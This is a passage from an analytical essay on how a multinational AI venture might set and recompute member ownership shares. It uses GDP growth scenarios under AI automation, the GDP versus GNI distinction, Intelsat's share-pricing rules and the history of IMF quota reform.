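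They then simulated an equal rise in preparedness everywhere, taking account of each country's mix of industries. Annual growth rose least in Cambodia. The increase was 0.6 percentage points larger in the average advanced economy and 0.4 points larger in the average emerging one. If a member with a 25% share grew 0.2 points faster than everyone else for ten years, its share would rise to about 25.4%.

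This result agrees with the IMF model's, but it's weak evidence about AI. In 2023 most companies had barely started using generative AI, so a two-point effect seems surprisingly large. The method controls for anything that affected a whole country or industry, but the effect might instead reflect office work recovering faster from the pandemic in well-prepared countries.

### Shares and growth in 2026

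So far, leading in AI hasn't given the United States a larger share of the world economy. World Bank data in World Report Now's *GDP by country* put American GDP at $30.8 trillion in 2025, or 26.1% of the world total. The IMF forecasts in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) imply 25.5% for 2026, although the two sources may not be exactly comparable. Voronoi's *The $150 Trillion Global Economy in 2030* (2026) implies about 25.1% for 2030, while China's share rises from 16.8% to 17.3%. A GDP key based on these forecasts would shift about half a percentage point towards China in four years.

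The American Bazaar reports IMF figures in which the United States accounts for 9.9% of world growth in 2026. That is well below its share of about 15% of world GDP adjusted for purchasing power, so a key based on that measure of GDP would reduce US ownership.

Associated Press' *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) gives the IMF's October growth forecasts for 2026: 3.1% for the world, 2.3% for the United States, 4.5% for China and 1.1% for the euro area. If a member with a 25% share grew at 2.3% while the average was 3.1%, its share would fall by about 0.2 of a percentage point a year.

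AI investment is already changing where growth happens, but part of the benefit goes to countries that supply the equipment. Lawder (2026) reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that the IMF raised its forecasts especially for makers of AI hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. When an American company fills a data centre with imported chips, the chips count towards the output of the country that made them.

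War can change countries' shares of world GDP much faster than AI. According to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), the IMF expected the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by at least 10% in 2026 because of the conflict in the Middle East. Each country would lose more than 12% of its share of world GDP in one year. In the IMF's AI model, low-income countries lose less than 2% of their share over ten years.

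Forecasters expect AI to add more to growth later, but few expect anything like the industrial revolution. The World Bank (2026) estimated in June that, on optimistic assumptions, the 2030s could bring the strongest world growth since the 1970s. AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast growth of roughly 5% a year in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. Economists and experienced forecasters expected less. If one member's economy grew at 5% a year for ten years and the others' at 3%, its share would rise from 25% to 28.8%, an increase more than ten times that in the IMF's high case.

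### A ten-year delay in automation

A simple model of delayed automation, which appeared in 2026, produces much more drift. It treats the economy as a large set of tasks that either people or machines can do. If machines do a fraction *f* of the tasks, total output is

*Y* = (*K* ÷ *f*)^*f* × (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*),

where *K* is the stock of machines and *L* is the amount of labour. An economy can build machines much faster than it can raise workers. As *f* rises, a shortage of workers holds production back less, and growth speeds up.

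In the central case, the leading economies take 15 years to automate fully. The fraction of tasks automated follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest tasks remain. Fifteen years is a rough midpoint between the about five years that the speed of AI research would suggest and the forty years that earlier technologies could take, as the electric motor did, for example, to take over American factories. Growth at full automation is 18% a year, a figure from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

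Poorer countries follow the same curve ten years later, largely because automation pays less where wages are low. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves its owner $15,000 if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but loses $48,000 if it replaces one in Malawi who costs $2,000. The robot has to become much cheaper before anyone in Malawi would buy it. In the model,

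lag in years = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage).

If machine costs halve every three years and machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country, the lag is about ten years, because a tenfold fall in cost takes about 3.3 halvings.

There is some historical evidence for this lag. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied the spread of 25 technologies across 139 countries. New technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they once did, and the internet arrived only about six years late. But the gap in how intensively countries use new technologies has widened. A farmer in Benin can use a chatbot today, but automating the farm work would take machines, reliable electricity and credit.

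After 25 years, incomes in low- and middle-income countries outside China are about a fifth of what they would have been with no lag. If ordinary growth is 2% a year, full automation adds 16 percentage points. A country that misses ten years of that extra growth ends up poorer by a factor of e^(0.16 × 10), or about five.

These countries have 5.4 billion people, an average income of about $4,200 and roughly 18% of world GDP. The table shows how that share would change if ordinary growth were 2% everywhere and the United States, China and all other rich countries automated together on a symmetric S-curve.

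| Year | Growth in leading economies | Developing countries' share | United States' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 17.7% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 17.4% | 25.6% |
| 10 | 10.2% | 14.5% | 26.5% |
| 15 | 18.0% | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| 25 | 18.0% | 4.2% | 29.7% |

The developing countries lose about three quarters of their share, although their economies roughly quadruple. The United States gains only four percentage points, because China, Europe and Japan grow about as fast. A 30% ceiling on the largest member would therefore have no effect here, and only a floor or a population component would protect the poorer members. After year 25 the shares stop changing, since all members grow at 18%, but the developing countries don't recover what they lost.

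The lag seems easier to defend than the 18%. Most economists expect AI to add at most about one percentage point to annual growth, and full automation would require machines that can do nearly all physical work, from cooking to construction. If robots stayed much worse than people at such work, growth would level off earlier and poorer countries could specialise in what robots can't do. AI could also shorten the lag, for example by supplying engineering knowledge that a chemical plant in Nigeria can't find locally.

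Even a fixed lag may be optimistic. In 1800, income per person was about five times as high in Britain as in Mali, and today it is about 25 times as high. Many countries never completed the earlier transitions, so some might never reach full automation either.

### When growth keeps accelerating

In the lag model, growth stops rising at 18%. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers growth that keeps accelerating. Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can use its output to make more workers, which produce more output in turn. Forethought represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

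*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is GDP at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. At any moment the growth rate is *kY*, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose the leader's economy initially grows at 3% a year, and a country half its size initially grows at 1.5%. The leader's economy is 3.5 times as large as the other country's after 20 years and 11 times as large after 30, when the leader is growing at 30% a year. The equation makes the leader's GDP infinite shortly after year 33, so it can only describe growth until some physical limit slows that growth.

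Forethought also shows how a fixed lead in time can become a huge lead in output. At today's 3% growth, a country with 50% more GDP than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same path, still 14 years apart, to the point where GDP doubles every two years, that lead will equal seven doublings, and the leader's economy will be 128 times as large as its rival's.

Forethought's historical comparison is Britain, whose share of world GDP rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American share is 25% and can't rise eightfold, so Forethought instead multiplies by eight the ratio between the American economy and the rest of the world economy. That ratio is now 1 to 3. At 8 to 3, the United States would have about 72% of world GDP, and the same calculation gives China two thirds.

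That would be a rise of 47 points, compared with 17 for the leader in the four-member example. To get there in ten years, the United States would have to grow by about 27% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%. Over 25 years, 12% a year would be enough.

The British comparison is probably too generous. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain had about 3% of world GDP in 1700 and 9% in 1870, so an eightfold rise requires a much earlier starting point. If the American economy gained on the rest of the world as much as Britain's did between those two dates, the United States would have a little over half of world GDP. The blog post *Britain Was Too Small* adds that Western Europe as a whole pulled ahead, while Britain gained little on its neighbours. If AI follows that pattern, the main gap will open between groups of countries.

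Trade weakens the result in a similar way. The hyperbolic equation treats each country as if it grew alone, but countries that trade share many of the inputs to growth. If the United States still had 25% of world GDP and stopped trading, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world GDP to outgrow all the others combined, and Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI. Even then, no country makes everything it needs, so a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output to a third of its previous level.

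The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world GDP, so as a bloc they might outgrow the rest of the world without such an increase. If they were the venture's only members, that growth would hardly affect their shares, because a GDP key depends only on the relative size of members' economies. Shares would drift far more in a venture with worldwide membership than in one whose members all had access to the same AI.

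The objection that Forethought finds most convincing is that technology spreads between countries. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. If a German company used an American AI system to build better robots in a German factory, Germany's GDP would rise, and the robots could then build more robots there.

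In *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an online discussion of the argument, one critic replied that leaks, spying and copying happen at human speed, so if the leader made progress a hundred times faster than normal, its ideas wouldn't reach other countries a hundred times faster. This is a good reply where followers have to steal or rediscover a technology, but it is weaker if the leader's own companies sell it to them. AI could also help followers copy faster.

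If American companies bought the German factories, the effect on shares would depend on whether the members had based the key on GDP or GNI. The factories' output would still count towards German GDP, but the profits would count towards American GNI, which includes income from abroad. A GNI key would therefore give the United States a larger share, while a GDP key would barely change.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to ban profitable sales and resist pressure from its own companies. The 72% is therefore best read as an outcome a determined leading country might reach. A venture that shared its models with all members would make such an outcome less likely among them.

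### Review intervals at high growth rates

The European Central Bank recalculates its key every five years, and at ordinary growth rates an AI venture could safely do the same. The table shows how far a member's share would move between two reviews if it starts at 25% and the other members grow at 2% a year.

| Member's growth per year | Its true share after five years | Gap just before the review (points) | Time until the key is one point out of date |
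|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 25.9% | 0.9 | 5.4 years |
| 5% | 27.8% | 2.8 | 22 months |
| 10% | 32.7% | 7.7 | 8 months |
| 20% | 42.9% | 17.9 | 4 months |

If the member's economy grew 3% a year, the venture could miss a review without much harm. If it grew 20% a year, the member would have 43% of combined GDP while still holding 25% of the venture. At that rate, the venture would have to recompute the shares more than three times a year to keep them as accurate as five-yearly reviews do at 3% growth.

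Old data makes this worse. On the European Central Bank's timetable, the GDP figures behind a new key are on average about six years old when it takes effect, and about 11 years old just before the next one. By that point, a member with a 25% share under the key would have about 27% of the members' GDP if its economy had grown 3% a year, and two thirds if it had grown 20% a year.

More frequent reviews would also have drawbacks. Statisticians revise quarterly GDP figures for years, and a boom in new products would make GDP harder to measure. Exchange rates swing a lot from year to year. At market rates, a 10% rise in a member's currency would lift its share from 25% to 26.8%, six times the increase in the IMF's high case over a decade.

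Members could divide profits using quick estimates and correct the payments when better figures arrived. They couldn't correct votes this way, because a decision to release a model would stand even if a member was later found, from revised statistics, to have voted with too large a share. This is a reason to recompute profit shares more often than voting shares, at least while growth is fast.

### Telling the cases apart

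At the first five-yearly review, the members might not be able to tell which kind of growth they were facing. In the IMF's high case, AI adds 2.4% to world output in five years. On the S-curve above, it adds about 2.5% to the leading economies' output over the same period, and the developing countries' share falls by only 0.3 percentage points. By year ten, the extra output on the S-curve is about 27%, five times the American gain in the IMF's high case.

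A better early sign would be growth rates that keep rising. On the S-curve, growth in the leading economies passes 5% a year during the seventh year. Several years above 5% in large rich economies would be hard to reconcile with the IMF model, especially if growth kept rising after spending on data centres had levelled off. A single strong year would prove little, because a rush to buy chips can temporarily raise growth in a country such as South Korea.

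The members should also watch physical industries such as agriculture, transport and construction, which Gambacorta and colleagues rank among the least exposed to AI. If output there began to grow quickly with fewer workers, full automation would look much more plausible. If growth sped up only in finance, software and other office work, the smaller estimates would probably be more accurate.

Measuring the lag requires knowing how many years pass before companies in poorer countries automate as much of their work as companies in the leading economies do now. Counting chatbot users instead would underestimate the lag by a lot. In the same model, a three-year lag would leave the developing countries with about 12% of world GDP after 25 years, compared with 4% for a ten-year lag.

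If growth followed Forethought's equation, large economies would grow faster than small ones, and the gap would widen as they grew. In 2026, however, the United States is growing more slowly than China, which has a smaller economy. If the leader began to stop its companies from selling their best AI systems even to other members of the venture, those members should expect far more drift than trade would normally allow.

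Waiting for conclusive evidence could hurt the developing countries. On the S-curve, their share falls by about three points in the first ten years and another six in the next five, so members who waited until year ten to agree on protections would already be in the period of fastest decline.

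## Whether recomputation adds to concentration or only follows it

On the S-curve, developing countries lose most of their share of world GDP because they automate later, and no ownership key can prevent that. Recomputing a GDP key then cuts their share of the venture too, but this doesn't necessarily leave income more concentrated than it would have been anyway.

A venture amplifies concentration if the leading member ends up with a larger share of all income than it would have had without the venture. For any member,

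final share = (1 − *v*) × share of other income + *v* × share of the venture,

where *v* is the venture's part of all the members' income. The venture's income here means its profit after members have earned a normal return on the money they put in. The formula implies that the venture raises a member's share of all income only if the member owns a larger share of the venture than it has of everything else.

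Suppose *v* is 10% and A, the leader in the worked example, has 42% of other income, the same as its share of GDP in year ten.

| Key | A's share of the venture | A's share of all income | D's share of the venture | D's share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, recomputed | 42.0% | 42.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Fixed at founding | 25.0% | 40.3% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Half GDP, half population | 23.5% | 40.1% | 22.2% | 6.1% |
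| Population | 5.0% | 38.3% | 40.0% | 7.9% |
| Contributions, with A paying extra | 60.0% | 43.8% | 3.0% | 4.2% |

A recomputed GDP key is neutral, since it leaves A with the same 42% of the members' combined GDP that it had without the venture. The contribution key amplifies concentration. If A paid in twice as large a fraction of its GDP as the others did, it would hold roughly 60% of the venture in year ten.

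A neutral key can still widen the absolute gap between members. In year ten, A's economy is 90.8 units larger than D's before the venture's payments and 100.9 units larger after them under the GDP key. Because D also has eight times A's population, the average person in A receives 78 times as much from the venture as the average person in D. Fixed shares widen the absolute gap too, because A receives 25% of the payments and D receives 7%.

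The result also depends on what would have happened without the venture. The table assumes nobody would have earned the venture's profits. If A would otherwise have built the same AI alone and kept all the profits, it would have had 47.8% of all income, and every key in the table would reduce concentration. A could afford to do this by year ten, so the comparison isn't far-fetched.

### How large the venture's income could be

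The choice between recomputed and fixed shares changes A's share of all income by 1.7 points at *v* = 10% and by 8.5 points at *v* = 50%. At 50%, the contribution key gives A a majority of all income.

Two economic models published in 2026 differ on who would earn most of the income from AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that buys its AI from a foreign owner. The owner charges more than the service costs to provide, and this extra profit settles at about 13% of the country's output. It reaches about a quarter if the owner's pricing power grows as AI spreads, and nearly half if AI also takes over a growing part of the economy. Competition drives down the profit on data centres and robots, so most of the lasting gains go to whoever owns the AI models.

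Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect nearly the reverse. They expect that once AI can do all the thinking, machines will become the scarce input, and the share of income going to physical capital, including computers and robots, will rise towards 100%. A venture that owned its models but rented its computing power might then earn very little.

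Wossnig's 13% depends on an assumed markup, so it shows what would happen if model owners kept their pricing power but is not evidence that they will. Growiec and colleagues largely leave open the question of market power. If several companies offered similar models, prices would probably fall and their account would describe the outcome better. Forethought proposes a venture with a monopoly, which would be closer to Wossnig's case.

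### Whose income GDP measures

The GDP key is neutral only if GDP shares match income shares. They often don't, because GDP, unlike GNI, includes profits that belong to foreigners.

Companies can partly choose which country's GDP their AI raises. If a foreign company charges a licence fee for its model, statisticians treat the fee as an import, which lowers GDP in the country that uses the model. If the company instead moves the intellectual property into a subsidiary there, users may notice no difference, but the profit counts towards that country's GDP even when the company takes it home, and statisticians subtract it only when they calculate GNI.

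Ireland's 2015 GDP jump came from moves of this kind. OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) explains that if an Irish company held the intellectual property for a product, the value added counted towards Irish GDP even when the company hired a factory abroad to make the product and sold it to customers in other countries. Irish households' disposable income rose by only 5.3% that year.

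The Central Statistics Office's *NIE 2016 Frequently Asked Questions* shows how much the growth rate depended on the measure:

| Measure, current prices | 2014 | 2015 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | €194.5bn | €262.0bn | 34.7% |
| GNI | €165.9bn | €207.2bn | 24.9% |
| Modified GNI | €154.5bn | €172.9bn | 11.9% |
| Net national income | €136bn | €150bn | 10.3% |

Ireland's GNI rose by a quarter, even though GNI is meant to exclude foreign profits, because of depreciation, the value that assets lose each year. When companies moved about €300 billion of assets to Ireland, depreciation jumped from €30 billion to €57 billion. Companies deduct depreciation before reporting profits, so their reported profits were smaller and statisticians had less to subtract from GDP. The depreciation stayed in GNI because a "gross" measure does not deduct it.

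Net national income subtracts depreciation too, which removes most of the distortion. Ireland also developed modified GNI, which leaves out depreciation on relocated intellectual property and leased aircraft, and the profits of foreign-owned companies that moved their headquarters there. An AI venture would do better with net national income, because statisticians in other countries already produce it.

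Irish GDP was still 1.8 times modified GNI in 2025, at €602.4 billion, according to the Central Statistics Office's *GDP grew by 8.0% in 2025 driven by multinational-dominated sectors* (2026). GDP grew by 8.0% that year, while gross national product, which is almost the same as GNI, grew by 1.0%. The figures also change after publication. The office's earlier *13% increase in nominal GDP in 2025, 4% increase in GNI* estimated GDP at €639 billion, about 6% higher.

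Transformative AI could widen the gap between GDP and GNI in many countries. In the framework that Growiec and colleagues use, the income from foreign-owned capital leaves the country. If foreigners own 30% of a country's capital and capital earns 40% of its income, 12% of GDP goes abroad. If capital's share of income rises to 90%, 27% of GDP does. Shares based on GDP would give such a country more of the venture than its residents' income justified, and would give the country that owned the capital too little. This error could reduce concentration.

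The venture's own profits could cause an error in the opposite direction. If the venture placed its models in a subsidiary in A, all of its income would count towards A's GDP. With *v* at 10%, A's GDP share would rise from 42% to 47.8%, although 58% of the venture's profits would still belong to other members. At the next recomputation, A would own 47.8% of the venture and have 42.6% of all income. If *v* were 50%, A would own 71% of the venture and have 56.5% of all income.

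If D hosted the venture instead, D's share would rise from 4.3% to 13.9%. Members might therefore compete to host it mainly to gain ownership. They could prevent this by excluding the venture's output from the GDP figures in the key, since its accounts would be available to them. Correcting GDP for relocated intellectual property in general would be much harder. The OECD considers it impossible, because statisticians would need confidential company data from many countries and would have to invent prices for deals between parts of the same company.

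A GNI key has a milder circularity. GNI includes dividends from the venture, so a member's share this year affects its share next year. If A started with 25% of the venture and 42% of other income, its share of the venture would be 40.3% after the first annual recomputation and 41.8% after the second. It would then approach 42% without passing it.

### Reinvested dividends and new data centres

The formula describes one year, but members can invest their dividends and earn more in later years. Suppose the members' other income stays constant apart from the return on these investments, and the venture's annual payout stays at its first-year level, when *v* was 10%. A invests all its dividends at home at a 10% return, while the others spend theirs on urgent needs. After ten annual payments, A's share of other income has risen from 42% to 46%, and a GDP key would raise its ownership to match.

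Fixing A's share at 25% would slow this but not stop it, since A would still reach 44.5% of other income. The cause is the difference in saving. If every member invested the same fraction of its dividends at the same return, a GDP key would leave their relative incomes unchanged. Poor governments will probably find it harder than rich ones to invest that fraction, so a GDP key may be less neutral over time than it looks in any single year.

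Wossnig models a country that owns none of the AI it uses. If the foreign owner spends its profits on local companies, it ends up with about 70% of the country's capital. If it takes the profits home as goods instead, it owns none of the capital, but the country invests less and its output is about three quarters of what it is in the first case. The 70% is the high end of the range, because that version of the model gives the foreign owner nothing to buy except local assets.

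A joint venture should do less damage, because the countries that pay for its AI also receive dividends. If use and ownership both follow GDP, each member gets back in dividends the profit that its users provide, so there is no net transfer between members. Under the contribution key, A's users would provide 42% of the profits, but A would receive 60%. The other members would provide the extra 18%, which is worth 1.8% of all income when *v* is 10%.

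Members could also tax the venture's sales where its customers are. In Wossnig's model, a 10% levy on AI revenue cuts the foreign owner's eventual share of capital from 69% to 51%. A 30% tax on profits leaving the country cuts that share to 40% if the government gives the proceeds to residents. The founding treaty would need to allow such taxes, since a venture owned by governments might otherwise be exempt.

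Votes can also affect growth, because members decide where to build data centres. Forethought would put half of the venture's computing power in the United States and half in "a Founding Member country or countries", which presumably means the other founders, although the United States is a founding member too. The location of data centres isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could settle it with its 52% of the votes. In the worked example, a recomputed GDP key would raise A's share of the votes above 50% during the fifteenth year, and A could then choose sites alone under a simple majority.

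This could create a loop in which votes bring investment, investment raises GDP, and higher GDP brings more votes, though the direct effect is fairly small. Suppose the venture spends 2% of the members' combined GDP on data centres each year, all of them in A, and half of the money goes to local suppliers. A's GDP share rises from 42% to about 42.6%, and falls back when construction stops.

Data centres may matter less in the long run than the ownership of models. In Wossnig's analysis, moving 80% of the servers abroad doesn't change the foreign owner's eventual share of the country's capital, because the lasting profits come from the models. But this result leaves out the skills that local engineers and suppliers would gain from the work. It also leaves out security, and a government might want data centres on its territory mainly to control them in a crisis.

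### How Intelsat settled changes in ownership

When recomputation moves ownership from one member to another, the treaty also has to set a price for the transfer. Intelsat's Operating Agreement, which accompanied the permanent terms of 1971, had detailed rules for recomputing shares and for pricing transfers.

Under Article 6, each member's share equalled its percentage of all members' use of the satellites. Intelsat recalculated the shares every 1 March from use over the previous six months. It measured a member's use by dividing the charges the member owed by the number of days they covered, and ignored any member whose charges covered fewer than 90 days. A member that used the satellites for 100 days therefore counted as much as one that used them at the same daily rate for all six months.

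Every member held at least 0.05%, even if it had used nothing. Intelsat also recalculated shares when a member joined or left. A member whose share was due to rise could keep its old share if it asked to and other members agreed to take the difference. Members had no similar right to refuse a decrease.

Under Article 7, Intelsat based the price of shares on the original cost of its satellites and other assets, minus accumulated depreciation, loans and unpaid bills. It adjusted this value if it had paid members too much or too little for the use of their capital. Members whose shares rose paid this adjusted value multiplied by the increase, and members whose shares fell received the corresponding amount. If the assets had cost $1 billion, with $400 million of depreciation and $100 million of debt, a member whose share rose from 10% to 12% would have paid 2% of $500 million, or $10 million.

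This was a reasonable price for Intelsat because Article 8 limited its profits. Charges had to cover costs and a return on members' capital, and the board had to keep that return close to the cost of money on world markets, with an allowance for risk. An asset that earns only a normal return is worth about what its owner has put into it. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* also required Intelsat to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service, so a large owner couldn't make extra profit by getting cheaper access.

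An AI venture might earn far more than a normal return. Suppose its book value, calculated by Intelsat's method, is $150 billion, but it earns a steady $200 billion a year. An investor who required a 10% return would value it at $2 trillion. If the venture replaced its founding shares with GDP shares in year ten of the worked example, A's share would rise by 17 percentage points.

| Member | Change in share (points) | Payment at book value | Market value of the stake that moves | Gain or loss |
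|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +17.0 | Pays $25.5bn | $340.0bn | +$314.5bn |
| B | −3.6 | Receives $5.4bn | $72.4bn | −$67.0bn |
| C | −10.7 | Receives $16.0bn | $213.6bn | −$197.6bn |
| D | −2.7 | Receives $4.0bn | $53.9bn | −$49.9bn |

Compared with keeping the founding shares, A pays $25.5 billion for an additional stake worth $340 billion. These sums matter to governments, but they would hardly change the world distribution of income, because a profit of $200 billion is less than 0.2% of world GDP. A venture that earned 10% of world income would move far larger sums.

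By this test, recalculating shares at the book price does not amplify concentration. If the members paid in the whole $150 billion, A has now provided 42% of it and receives 42% of the profits. With *v* at 10%, A has 42.0% of all income, the same as it would without the venture. If A got the extra shares for nothing, it would have slightly more, about 42.1%. If it bought them at a price based on the full $340 billion, the payment would cancel the value of its extra dividends and leave it with 40.3%, the same as under fixed shares.

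The other members still have good reason to object, because they put up 75% of the money when the venture might have failed but receive 58% of the profits once it has succeeded. The book price could also hurt A. If the venture were worth only $50 billion, A would pay $25.5 billion for a stake worth $8.5 billion. But A probably wouldn't have outgrown the others if AI had disappointed, so it would buy more shares mainly when they are valuable.

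Giving members a right to refuse an increase in their share, as Intelsat did, wouldn't help much. Nobody wants to refuse when shares are worth more than their price, and members that want to refuse when shares are worth less can't find anyone to take the increase instead.

A low price for shares would also reward members for manipulating the key. If an AI venture copied Intelsat's use-based shares, a member could run extra AI jobs for the six months before the March calculation. Each additional point would cost $1.5 billion, which the member would get back if its share fell the next year. In the meantime it would collect $2 billion in profits, so it could spend well over $1 billion on useless computing and still make a profit.

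### Other ways of pricing a stake

The ECB includes somewhat more in its price than Intelsat did. It counts revaluation accounts, which record gains in the value of assets such as gold since the ECB acquired them, but leaves out future profits.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which provides banking services to central banks, forced out its private shareholders and offered them 16,000 Swiss francs a share. Three of them took the bank to a tribunal. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the tribunal upheld the exclusion but awarded them a proportionate share of the bank's net asset value, minus 30%, which was the formula BIS already used when central banks bought new shares. One estimate from 2000 put net asset value at about 34,000 francs a share, so the formula gave roughly 23,800, almost 50% more than the offer.

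For an AI venture, the 30% discount would matter less than how the accounts define an asset. If the accounts valued the venture's models at what buyers would pay, putting the whole venture at $2 trillion, A would owe $238 billion for its 17 points. If the accounts recorded only depreciated costs, A would owe about $18 billion.

A treaty that sets no price for shares is worse for the member giving them up. The UK Parliament's *Brexit*, a committee report on Britain's departure from the European Investment Bank, describes such a case. Britain owned 16.1% of the bank and agreed to take back its paid-in capital of just under €3.5 billion, in 12 yearly instalments without interest. It received none of the bank's retained earnings, although a proportional share would have been about €7.6 billion. A Treasury official told the committee that the bank's statute had no procedure for repaying a departing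 shareholder. Britain chose to leave the EU, so its position was weaker than that of a member whose share falls because another economy has grown faster.

### Comparing the remedies

Members could recompute all shares at market value, recompute only votes, or apply the new key only to new shares. The table shows the effect of each in the example, assuming that in the last two cases the venture sells $200 billion of new shares and A buys 42% of them.

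| Rule | A's votes | A's share of profits | A pays | A's gain at the others' expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute all shares at book value | 42.0% | 42.0% | $25.5bn | $314.5bn |
| Recompute all shares at market value | 42.0% | 42.0% | $340bn | None |
| Recompute votes only | 42.0% | 25.0% | Nothing | None |
| Apply the key to new shares, sold at market value | 26.5% | 26.5% | $84bn | None |
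| Apply the key to new shares, sold at book value | 34.7% | 34.7% | $84bn | $180bn |

Recomputing shares at a fair market price transfers no wealth between members, but A still gains 17 points of the votes. Financially, the members would do just as well to keep their founding shares, so the main effect of recomputation at this price is to shift control to A. A price based on ordinary profits wouldn't include any payment for that control, and the other members could reasonably ask for more.

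The members would also need a way to find the price. Forethought's plan to sell 23% of the equity in stages could help them find it if outside investors bid. Companies would receive profits but no votes, so their bids would show what the profits alone were worth. The members would have to let enough investors see the accounts, which might be difficult if the venture kept its most capable models secret.

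A market price could also stop poor countries from taking up larger shares. If D grew at 15% a year and A at 4%, D's share would rise by about 7.5 points. Buying those points would cost about $150 billion at market value, compared with $11 billion at book value. The venture could let D pay out of its extra dividends, about $15 billion a year. That would take about 13 years with a loan at 4% interest, but at 10% the dividends would cover only the interest.

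Fixing profit shares and recomputing votes avoids the need for a transfer price, but members can use their votes to take value that their profit shares don't give them. Suppose A's companies use 42% of the service while A owns 25% of the profits. If A persuaded the board to cut prices by a total of $100 billion, its companies would save $42 billion and it would lose $25 billion in dividends. Charging all customers the same price, as Intelsat did, wouldn't prevent this, because A gains from lower prices when its share of use is larger than its share of profits. The treaty would need a pricing rule that voters couldn't easily change.

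Members could do the reverse, fixing votes and recomputing profits. This would prevent A from gaining more power over where the venture builds, but it would bring back the problem of the transfer price.

If the key applies only to new shares, members keep the shares they already own, and a government that doesn't buy can see in advance how far its percentage will fall. The venture still has to sell the new shares at market value. At book value, $200 billion would buy 57% of the enlarged venture, and members who bought few of the new shares would lose much of their stake.

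If new shares are issued at market value, ownership changes slowly. A's stake would rise from 25% to only 26.5%, and it would reach 35% only if new shares made up 59% of the venture. Issuing that many shares is plausible in the early years, when each training run might cost more than the whole venture was worth. Once the venture became very profitable, it could pay for most of its expansion itself and would rarely need to issue shares. If growth rates diverged only then, as they do on the S-curve, there would be almost no new shares to divide under the new key.

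## What happened when international bodies tried to change founding shares

The IMF and the World Bank change their members' percentages mainly by issuing new shares and dividing them unevenly. Both hold regular reviews meant to keep shares close to members' weight in the world economy, but the IMF last agreed to realign them in 2010 and the World Bank in 2018.

### The IMF's rules for changing quotas

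The IMF's founding treaty requires a general review of quotas at least every five years, but the governors propose changes only if they consider them appropriate. A change needs 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block any change on its own.

The IMF can't change a member's quota, which is a sum of money, without that member's consent. But if other members' quotas rise and its own stays the same, its percentage share falls whether it consents or not. Members can protect their percentages only through the rule that quota changes need 85% of the votes, which lets a member or group of members with more than 15% block a change.

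No member has to accept a smaller quota, so shares usually change only when the total grows. Suppose the members of the worked example have put 100 into their venture and want to replace the founding shares with GDP shares in year ten. D's share has to fall from 7% to 4.3% while its stake stays at 7, so the total has to rise to about 163. A would contribute 43 of the new 63, B 16, C 3 and D nothing. A venture that had no use for 63% more capital couldn't fully realign its shares this way.

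In 2010 the IMF needed more capital, and members agreed to double total quotas and move about six percentage points of quota share to underrepresented countries. China, Brazil and India gained, mainly at the expense of European countries, according to Lawder and Shalal of Reuters. But the U.S. Code's *Congressional authorization needed for certain actions* bars the American government from consenting to a change in its own quota unless Congress authorises it. Congress took five years to do so, and the new quotas came into force in January 2016.

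The next two reviews did not change members' shares. The first ended in 2020 without a general quota increase. In the second, members agreed in December 2023 to raise every quota by 50%, which leaves each member's percentage the same.

### How large the gap is

Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques point out in *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* that emerging and developing economies have 60% of world GDP but only 40% of the IMF's votes. The 60% figure adjusts for purchasing power. At market exchange rates, these countries have about 40% of world GDP, which matches their share of the votes. The IMF's formula blends the two measures, which gives them about 48% of world GDP, eight points more than their share of the votes.

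China alone accounts for about that much. It has 6.1% of the votes, while strict use of the formula would give it 13.8%. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques found that strict use would reduce the voting power of emerging regions outside Asia and cut the quotas of many of the poorest members. Those countries have a good argument for more votes, but little reason to fight for the existing formula. The formula Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques prefer would raise the quotas of emerging and developing economies other than China from 32% to 36% of the total.

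Increasing the share of basic votes would help small members without a new formula. By one calculation, basic votes could rise from 5.5% of the total to 14.3% before the United States lost its veto. China would lose votes, though, so it would want something else in return.

### The Diriyah principles and the stalled increase

In 2024 the ministers who guide the IMF promised to develop possible approaches to realigning members' quota shares by June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project (2025), which campaigns for reform of the IMF and World Bank, criticised them for postponing this to spring 2026 and reducing it to a set of principles.

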